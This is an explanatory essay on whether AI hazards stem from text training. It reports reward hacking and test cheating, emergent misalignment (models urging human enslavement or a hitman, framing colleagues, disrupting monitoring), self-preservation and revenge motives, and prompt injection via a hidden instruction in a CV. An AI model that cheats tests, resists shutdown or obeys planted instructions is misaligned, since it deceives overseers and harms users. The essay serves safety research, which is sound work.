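Imitating plans works badly when a task is long or unusual, so developers also train the model on the tasks themselves with reinforcement learning. This adds the parts of the recipe that the loop lacked, because the reward serves as a score and the repeated attempts amount to a search.

It is less clear how much new ability this training creates. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examined language models trained on problems with checkable answers, particularly in mathematics and programming. The base models, as they were before this training, could already produce the same lines of reasoning as the trained models. As training continued, the range of problems the models could solve often narrowed. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs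 of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes good but unlikely answers more common, which still matters a great deal in practice. If a pretrained model had a 0.1% chance of solving a hard problem (Byrnes's made-up figure), it would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, and somebody would have to check them all. At 30% per attempt, nine attempts would be enough. An agent that must get 20 steps right in a row can't work until each step is reliable.

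The question is still open. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do when the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. The 2025 result also concerns mathematics and programming problems, not long tasks with tools, and methods have changed since. That result doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general, because some agents start with no pretrained ability.

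### Two routes to a diamond

Researchers have built both kinds of agent for Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a large world, gather materials and make tools. Collecting a diamond takes many steps, because a player needs wood to make the first tools and better tools to mine harder materials.

Voyager, an agent built by Wang and colleagues, uses GPT-4 without any further training. GPT-4 receives a written description of the agent's surroundings and possessions, and a standing goal of discovering as many different things as possible. It proposes a task and writes a program to carry it out. If the program fails, Voyager adds the error message to the prompt and GPT-4 tries again. A separate GPT-4 query judges whether the task is complete. Voyager stores each successful program in a library to reuse in later programs.

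In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items. It made iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one. AutoGPT also made iron tools in every run but took over six times as many rounds. ReAct, which relied on a prompt loop alone, failed to make even a wooden tool.

GPT-4's knowledge seems to have contributed a lot. Replacing its proposed tasks with a random sequence cut the number of items by 93%, and using the weaker GPT-3.5 to write the code also reduced the number greatly. Some of Voyager's mistakes also look like guesses based on reading rather than on playing the game. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel.

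*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent trained without text. Its three neural networks correspond closely to the recipe. A world model predicts what would follow from possible actions, a critic estimates how much reward would result, and an actor learns to choose the actions that lead to the most reward. The actor trains on sequences that the world model generates, so most of the search takes place during training. During play, the actor chooses actions without planning ahead.

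DreamerV3 learned Minecraft from its own play, with rewards along a sequence of 12 items leading to a diamond. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at the game's 20 steps per second. Training took nine days on a single graphics processor. An experienced human player, who already knows how the game works, takes about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

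*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a later version, Dreamer 4, which learned mainly from recordings of human play. Its world model, which has two billion parameters, was trained on these recordings. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning inside the model's predictions, without practising in the real game. It reached diamonds using about a hundredth as much data as VPT, an earlier agent that also learned from human play. The world model's internal representations worked better for imitating players than those of Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model. Although Dreamer 4 learned without text, it still learned from human behaviour.

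| | Voyager | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of ability** | GPT-4's training, plus feedback in the prompt | About 58 days of its own play | Recordings of human play |
| **How it acts** | Code that calls ready-made game commands | Lower-level game controls | Mouse and keyboard actions |
| **Computing** | Up to 160 rounds of prompting, not counting GPT-4's training | One graphics processor for nine days | 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips |
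| **Result** | 63 items; a diamond tool in one of three runs | Diamonds for every trained agent | Diamonds without practice in the real game |

These results don't show which method is better at Minecraft. Voyager used a Minecraft scripting tool that handles details such as movement, while DreamerV3 had to learn from images. Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager with agents that learn from images. DreamerV3 also had some help, because its developers made blocks easier to break.

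The comparison is more useful for showing who has to do the work. Training GPT-4 took far more computation than nine days on one processor, but OpenAI had already done it, so Wang and colleagues needed only a program and some prompts. Changing the goal was also easy. In a new world, with its library from earlier play, Voyager obtained a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass, succeeding in all three attempts at each. DreamerV3's actor had learned to maximize one reward and would need more training for a new one.

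An agent therefore doesn't need text to act over thousands of steps in a complicated world. But text training makes agents much easier to build and redirect, which supports the critics' complaint about agentification. Neither kind of agent was general outside the game, though Voyager used a general model.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Branwen argues that few developers with a good predictor will hold to a decision not to turn it into an agent, partly because people slow machines down. If human checks take up a share h of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a person can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however good the AI becomes. Users also want results more than advice. A driver following directions would often rather the car drove itself.

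Branwen also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. It can also behave like a tool by taking no action, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool, provided it has learned when acting is useless.

The commercial argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, points out that AI companies are making their models more agentic because customers want it. The argument about intelligence is less convincing for language models, since they gained much of their ability by predicting text that somebody else had selected. Branwen himself calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though he thinks it the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Even if the best possible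 agent matches the best possible tool, an agent isn't necessarily better value at a given cost.

A planning tool might also recommend turning itself into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical owner who asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the owner's resources. Those resources include the tool, which may be faster and cleverer than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to let it act. A thorough search could lead a planner to this answer even if it had no ambition and had never read any text.

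### Designs for general AI without agency

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that developers provide general ability through many separate AI services. Each service would do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources, and then stop. Together, the services could do almost anything, including developing new services, without any single system pursuing a long-term goal.

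Drexler doesn't deny that people may build dangerous agents. A comment on LessWrong, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes him as writing that the importance of such concerns "is assumed, not debated". According to the comment, anyone who can build safe, general AI could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent, whether or not the safe system was made of tools. That seems right, since a user could connect a planning service to several other services in a loop. Drexler's model shows how an economy could have general AI without needing general agents, but people could still build them.

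Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a single system with general knowledge and no agency. They argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and a wide range of possible actions to escape human control. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and could do little except report probabilities.

One part of the system, its world model, would generate theories about what caused its data, favouring those that are simple and fit the data well. The other part would receive a question and a possible answer, and use all the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true. It would keep no memory from one question to the next. Each question would have one correct probability, given the theories and data, so the system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the world.

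Scientist AI would also learn from text in a different way. A language model trained on "the bridge is safe" learns that people write such sentences. Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence that someone wrote it, then estimate whether the bridge is safe and what else might have led the person to write it. Bengio and colleagues prefer this approach partly because they think a system that imitates people could pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

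Even a system that only answers questions can influence events. A forecast that a candidate will win may help her win. If either of two forecasts would come true because it was made, a pure predictor would in effect choose the outcome. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could also deliberately turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out each answer and feeding back what happened. The same loop turns a language model into an agent. They suggest having another copy of Scientist AI estimate the risk of each request and block any whose risk exceeds a threshold, but they don't think technical safeguards will be enough without laws and treaties.

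Scientist AI is still a research plan, so it doesn't yet disprove the claim that general AI must be agentic. If it works, it will show that an AI can have general knowledge without being an agent, but the other hazards will remain. Bengio and colleagues expect that people could misuse it to design biological weapons or write propaganda.

### How optional agency is

An AI trained from scratch by reinforcement learning is an agent from the start. DreamerV3's actor was learning to choose rewarding actions from the beginning of its training, even while it was still very bad at it. A pretrained language model can continue an argument or translate a paragraph without pursuing anything, and its developer can leave it like that or train it only to answer questions. Agency is therefore more optional in a language model than in a general agent trained from scratch. The critics' objection that language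 models are easily converted into agents is much weaker in this comparison, because the other system is already an agent.

A model's lack of a goal comes more from being trained to predict than from being trained on text. Evo 2 predicts DNA without pursuing a goal. Dreamer 4's developers had a working Minecraft simulator before they trained an agent to look for diamonds, and they could have stopped at the simulator. Text matters because the only very general predictors so far were trained on it.

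Training on text also brings a prediction model closer to being an agent than training on other data would. Human writing is full of people making plans and carrying them out, and a prompt can make a language model plan a burglary or a party. Genomes contain no such plans, and no DNA sequence will make Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, produce one. Branwen writes that he considered the danger of an agent hidden inside a tool mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents.

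Agency is easy to leave out of a language model, but also easy to add. The developer first decides whether to add it, and leading companies now routinely train their models to use tools and complete long tasks before releasing them. Even a developer who stopped at question answering would have to watch what customers built around the model. Wang and colleagues, for example, built Voyager by sending prompts to GPT-4, without access to its parameters.

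## Chatbot failures that also appear in systems without text training

Once a language model can act, its failures can do more harm than a bad answer. Hostile users can trick it. It may find a way to score well without doing the job, learn a goal its developers never intended, or pick up a habit from another model's output. Researchers have produced each of these failures in systems that never trained on text, so text training isn't necessary for any of them, though it may make them more common. People tend to blame the way chatbots learn because they mostly see these failures in chatbots.

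### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to look ahead from the promising moves.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own side of each game, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than copy it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

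The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers blocked that attack, a new adversary learned a better one, in which KataGo forms a large ring-shaped group of stones and then fails to protect it. The new adversary won over 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when it searched 10 million positions per move.

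The adversary that beats KataGo is otherwise bad at Go and loses to amateurs, but human experts have learned its ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was therefore a poor guide to how it would do against an opponent that searched for its weaknesses.

Later attempts to fix the problem have mostly failed. KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from ring positions, and the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) trained the adversary further against the new version, and its win rate went from 0% back up to 92%. They also had KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the earlier adversaries, but at a moderate level of search it lost 81% of its games to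 a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much computation.

Tseng and colleagues then tested a Go program that used a different kind of network, a transformer, and the ring attack worked on that too. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore positions in which both players share a blind spot. The newest KataGo network they tested, from May 2024, still lost 56% of its games to a new ring attack while searching 65,536 positions per move.

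It ought to be easy to build a robust system for Go, since there are few legal moves and playing well includes playing safely against a hostile opponent. A chatbot has to handle any text that anyone can type. Yet Go systems have a weakness equivalent to the jailbreaks that defeat chatbots' refusals, and so do image classifiers. Language gives an attacker many more inputs to try, but learned systems seem to have this weakness whether or not they are trained on text.

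### Rewards that miss the point

Reward hacking is when a system earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes the standard early example, an agent that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners by trial and error. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

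Developers often add small rewards along the way because an untrained agent would hardly ever finish the whole task and so would have nothing to learn from. DeepMind (2020) explained that these extra rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, this means that the bonus for moving from position s to position s′ depends only on the change in some measure Φ, such as the distance covered along the course:

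bonus = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If a boat loses on the way back whatever reward it gained on the way out, its total reward for a full lap is zero. But the targets in CoastRunners gave the reward again on every lap. Circling was therefore the best policy under that reward, and a more capable agent would only have circled more efficiently.

A language model rewarded for passing automatic tests can likewise learn to write code that passes without solving the problem. Unlike the boat, it may then misbehave in other situations too. Reinforcement learning produces the basic failure in both systems, because both learn from a score that only approximates what people want.

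Human data may even help prevent reward hacking. OpenAI suggested having the boat-racing agent imitate human players, since most people would try to finish the race. Pretraining on text is imitation on a very large scale, and it gives a language model information about the purpose of a boat race. An agent trained from scratch lacks this information, though having it won't prevent reward hacking if later training keeps rewarding it.

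### The wrong goal from the right reward

The boat's reward was badly chosen, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies competently. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent can score that well without pursuing the coin because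 it often runs into it by accident.

Langosco and colleagues wanted to separate this from plain incompetence, so they compared two explanations of an agent's recorded behaviour, τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward or other, and the other is that it is a device following rules with no goal. They call the failure goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

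p(τ | pursuing some reward) > p(τ | no goal)

An agent that stumbles about at random fails this test, while one that runs skilfully to the wrong place passes it.

Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so its developers could not have predicted this preference from the reward alone.

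In the most suggestive case, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was useful. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Omohundro predicted that agents would collect resources because resources help them reach their goals, but this agent kept collecting keys after extra keys had stopped helping.

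More varied training greatly reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent behave much better. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the developer has to know which feature to vary, which is easy with one coin and much harder when the goal is to be helpful.

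A language model could fail in the same way. If every request it was trained to refuse happened to be rude, it might learn to refuse rude requests and still comply with harmful ones that are polite. Unlike the CoinRun agent's developers, its developers can at least tell it in words which feature matters.

### Traits that travel through meaningless data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a failure they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on those numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal more often after this, although this training data contained no mention of owls.

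In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and a model of about 7 billion parameters. The model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before the training and 91.1% afterwards. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher chose them in 2.9%.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how this can happen in neural networks generally. It assumes that the teacher and student start with the same parameters and that the teacher then takes one small training step. In simplified form, let Δ be the resulting change in the teacher's parameters. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on some unrelated input. Let J be the matrix that describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The outputs of the two networks then differ by about JΔ, and a training step of size ε that reduces the squared difference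 changes the student's parameters by

εJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this change with the teacher's own change shows whether the two point the same way:

Δ · (εJᵀJΔ) = ε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction from the teacher. If the teacher's training changed the unrelated outputs at all, the student moves at least slightly in the same direction. The teacher's step followed the direction that most quickly reduced its error on its own task. So whether or not the models are trained on text, a small enough step by the student can't make the student worse at that task, to a first approximation, and will usually make it better.

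Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial parameters as the teacher, sees only random noise, and learns to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs.

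Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this experiment 100 times. The students recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Because the theorem covers only one training step, the researchers also checked all of training. The step that copied the teacher's outputs also pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition about 78% of the time. When the researchers removed that component, accuracy fell to 10%, but the students learned to copy the three outputs just as well. In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, students reached 75% if they shared the teacher's starting parameters and stayed at chance if they did not.

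In language models, the explanation is less settled. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences can pass between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs, but usually much more weakly. The researchers counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did. For those students, the table gives the median gain in the probability of naming the animal.

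| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 |

*The first three rows are for the Pythia family of small language models.*

The wider transfer may occur partly because some of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. The new lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. This fits poorly with *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that the signal depends on quirks of a shared network and cites earlier experiments in which shuffling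 the numbers destroyed it.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect in language models to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction to love cats pushes the teacher's activity in that direction, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers pushes the student's activity the same way. That account doesn't explain the digit classifier, so the two demonstrations may work differently. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, but Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all of a model's parameters.

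Text training affects which traits a model can pass on. A digit classifier can pass on only its skill with digits, while a language model has learned about cats, owls and much else. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues used student models that had trained on numbers to interpret prompts for an image generator. When the student's teacher model loved cats, one prompt for a favourite cute creature produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Students whose teacher hated cats also made the generator draw more cats, so the topic seems to transfer more reliably than the attitude.

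Companies routinely train models on other models' output. A filter that looks for documents on a dangerous subject would not flag a list of numbers.

### Commands and documents in one stream

Prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose a recruiter's program uses a language model to score job applications. The program combines its instructions with an applicant's CV and sends them to the model as one piece of text. If the applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve the application, the model may follow it.

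The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as the same kind of input, and an instruction in the CV can look much like one from the recruiter. The model may often tell them apart from context, but it relies on a learned judgement that an applicant can try to mislead.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Carelessly written websites used to insert visitors' text directly into SQL commands, so an attacker could type something that the database would run as part of the command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry separately, so the database treats the entry only as data, whatever it contains.

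David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark untrusted text, train the model to prioritise their own instructions, or try to detect attacks, but all these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can always rephrase. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing its powers. He thinks developers may never eliminate the problem and should concentrate on limiting what a misled model can do.

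A model has to learn language before it can obey a sentence in a CV, but the same problem would arise if it had learned language some way other than text training. For example, a warehouse robot might take spoken orders and also read the signs on the walls. If a stranger puts up a sign telling it to leave the back door open, the robot has to work out whether the sign has any authority over it. It would have the same difficulty if it had learned English from years of conversation and had never trained on a web page. People have this difficulty too, which is why fraudulent emails that appear to come from the boss still work.

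A system without text training can also follow planted instructions. A car that sets its speed from road signs may respond to a fake sign, even if its sign recogniser learned only from labelled photographs. The damage is limited because the sign can change only the car's speed, whereas a system that takes orders in ordinary language can be told to do anything it is capable of.

Developers can also make text-trained models much safer by changing how they control them. David C points to 2025 work at Google and ETH Zurich on designs that limit the damage. In one such design, a model that sees only the user's request decides what steps to take, while another model, with no access to tools, reads the document and returns a limited answer, such as a score. The hidden line in the CV might still get the applicant a better score, but it couldn't make the system email the recruiter's files to someone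 else. He also recommends that a model reading material from an outsider should have no more powers than the outsider has.

Both models in that arrangement could have trained on the whole web, so most of the danger comes from how developers instruct them. Text training still contributes, because it made natural language such an easy and flexible way to control software that developers adopted it everywhere. Separation won't work for every job. If a user asks an assistant to deal with whatever is in his inbox, the emails are supposed to influence what it does, and a rigid boundary can't separate reasonable requests from malicious ones.

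The remedies depend on which of three causes is at work.

| Cause | Failures | Case without text training | What developers can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned systems in general** | Weakness to hostile inputs; reward hacking; wrong goals; hidden transfer of traits | Go programs, the racing boat, the coin and maze agents, the digit classifier | Rewards, variety of training, choice of teacher model |
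| **Language as a control interface** | Obeying instructions hidden in documents | Only a limited one, such as a car that obeys a fake road sign | The system's powers, and which parts of it read untrusted text |
| **The content of human writing** | Recalling dangerous facts from documents; imitating harmful plans that people have described | None, because the model is reproducing what people wrote | The text used for training |

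## Motives and behaviour learned from human writing

People write about what they want, fear and resent. A model that learns to predict this writing has to learn how these motives work, because they affect what a person in a story or an argument does next. If the motives influence how the finished system behaves, they are the best candidates for hazards specific to text training, because an AI that learned without human writing would have to get them from somewhere else.

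### How a chatbot gets its character

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. They quote a story, partly written by a Claude model that had only been pretrained, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. He gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent what each character knew and wanted.

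To make a chatbot, a developer presents each conversation as a script between a user and an Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Post-training rewards some lines and discourages others. Marks and colleagues, who credit earlier writers with the idea, think post-training mostly changes what kind of character the model takes the Assistant to be. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would answer the request that way.

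In its simplest form, this is Bayes' rule. Let c be a possible character for the Assistant, x the request and y the answer that training rewards. Then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

so the characters most likely to give that answer become more probable. To take some made-up numbers, suppose the model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer and a 1% probability that it is a saboteur. The conscientious programmer leaves an unmentioned security flaw in 2% of programs, and the saboteur does so in 80%. One training example with such a flaw raises the saboteur's probability from 1% to 29%, and a second raises it to 94%. If the user had asked for a flawed program to use in a lesson, both characters would have supplied one, and the probability would have stayed at about 1%.

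Some of the evidence for this account is hard to explain in any other way. A Claude model running a vending-machine business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning themselves, with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so this doesn't show that the model had one. But Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this particular goal. An AI trained without human writing might well acquire a harmful goal, but there would be no reason for that goal to be making paperclips.

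### Imitated drives and useful ones

In a written statement to the US Senate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that developers train language models to imitate humans, not to achieve specific objectives. He expects this to give the models "human-like" objectives that nobody can identify. Bengio and colleagues share this concern, particularly about self-preservation, and it is one reason they prefer Scientist AI.

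Copying a person's goal is different from helping with it. A manager who wants to keep her job would like an assistant that helps her keep it. An assistant that had copied her goal would try to keep its own position, and might argue with anyone who planned to replace it. People routinely use persuasion to get what they want, so a model that copies them could have a reason to persuade people even if no user had asked it to and no reward had encouraged it.

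Instrumental convergence predicts some of the same behaviour without any imitation of humans, as Omohundro's chess robot illustrates. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that self-preservation in AI is "not some human desire to continue living" but a means to other goals (transcript on openparliament.ca).

An AI that resists being switched off could therefore have learned this from people, worked it out from its goal, or both. But instrumental reasoning explains only behaviour that helps with some goal. People also do many things that don't help them, and a model can copy those too. Marks and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Panic doesn't help anyone win the game, but it is common in writing about people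 under pressure. Revenge would likewise be useless to an agent that cared only about finishing its work, but Marks and colleagues warn that a model might portray the Assistant as resentful if people seem to have mistreated it, and that the Assistant might then sabotage its developer out of revenge.

Researchers can also try to separate the causes by experiment, and most experiments so far have changed the training text. If imitation produces a behaviour, changing the text should change the behaviour even when the task stays the same. If instrumental reasoning produces it, the behaviour should depend on whether it helps with the task.

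### Insecure code and its side effects

In February 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reported that training a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in general. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. The researchers called it emergent because, in work on language models, that word describes unexpected behaviour that appears only in sufficiently large or capable models.

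In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. They asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It said that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers about half the time, while weaker models hardly ever did.

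Three groups of comparison models did not develop this broad misbehaviour. One group learned to write secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training examples had asked for the flaws, for purposes such as teaching. The team trained ten models on the original insecure code and six in each comparison group, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Since asking for the flaws prevented the effect, Betley and colleagues suspect that it depends on the intention an answer seems to reveal, which the saboteur calculation also predicts.

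Taken literally, though, that calculation predicts far more misbehaviour than the experiments found. After 6,000 examples, the saboteur's probability would be almost 100%, and the model would misbehave in nearly every answer. Misbehaviour was also more common when a question resembled the training data, for example when the model had to answer inside a piece of Python code. The models seem to have learned partly that the Assistant is malicious in general and partly that it is malicious when it writes code.

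Other evidence connects the effect to pretraining more directly. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o in which a pattern of internal activity grew stronger after harmful fine-tuning. Misbehaviour increased when the researchers strengthened this pattern and decreased when they suppressed it. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. The fine-tuning apparently made the model draw on a type of character it had already learned in pretraining.

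Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question, measured before the harmful fine-tuning, helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case of a model learning the narrow task equally well with less of the wider misalignment. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a pretrained model that had no post-training, so the effect doesn't depend on developers first teaching the model to behave well.

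One of their other experiments is harder to interpret. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of these lists, leaving out the instruction. The copies also gave misaligned answers, mainly when the questions were formatted like the training data. The lists often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, so the copies may have become misaligned because of what those numbers mean to people. But subliminal learning works best when the model that produces the data and the model trained on it are the same, as they were here, so the misalignment could have been passed on even if none of the numbers had meant anything.

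An AI without text training could show a simpler version of emergent misalignment. If an agent used the same internal mechanism to play a dozen games, training it to play destructively in one might make it destructive in the rest. But nothing in a game connects careless programming with praise for Nazis, which was another of GPT-4o's responses. Human writers make that connection because they tend to give a villain several bad qualities.

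### From cheating to other misconduct

Developers don't normally train models on sabotaged code, but they do reward models for passing automatic tests, and some models learn to pass by cheating. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to cheat on the company's programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. This is more worrying than the insecure-code result because it could happen by accident during ordinary training.

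Outsiders have neither Claude's parameters nor the details of Anthropic's training, so they can't repeat that experiment exactly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes an attempt at the UK's AI Security Institute to reproduce it with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models hard programming problems and left three ways to cheat. For instance, a program could exit with a success signal before the tests had checked its answers.

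As in Anthropic's experiment, some models learned about the cheats from a prompt that also asked them not to cheat, while others learned about them by first training on about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded any program that passed the tests, even by cheating.

All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, but only two did so after training on the invented documents. The wider misconduct was much less consistent. In a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, a 7-billion-parameter model did so 65% of the time in one training run and 39% in a second. A 32-billion-parameter model did so 25% and 15% of the time in its two runs. Yet these models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 4% of the open questions from the insecure-code study. The 7-billion-parameter model also became slightly more misaligned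 when it was trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled, so cheating may not explain all of its misconduct.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that the open models may not associate cheating with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does. They think the misconduct spreads when a model infers from having done something bad that it is a bad model, which requires it to regard the cheating as bad and as its own. Many open models have a weak sense of identity and struggle even to name themselves. If this explanation is right, the spread from cheating to other misconduct depends on a moral judgement that the model learned from human writing, and a model that didn't regard cheating as wrong might cheat without misbehaving in other ways.

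One way to test this is to change how the prompt presents the cheating. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable for this task. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for bullying. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that describing the cheating more permissively reduced the wider misconduct. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on their smallest model and got a less clear result. The highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitoring system occurred with inoculation prompts. This suggests that the method may not work on every model, but they ran each version only once, so it doesn't refute the original finding.

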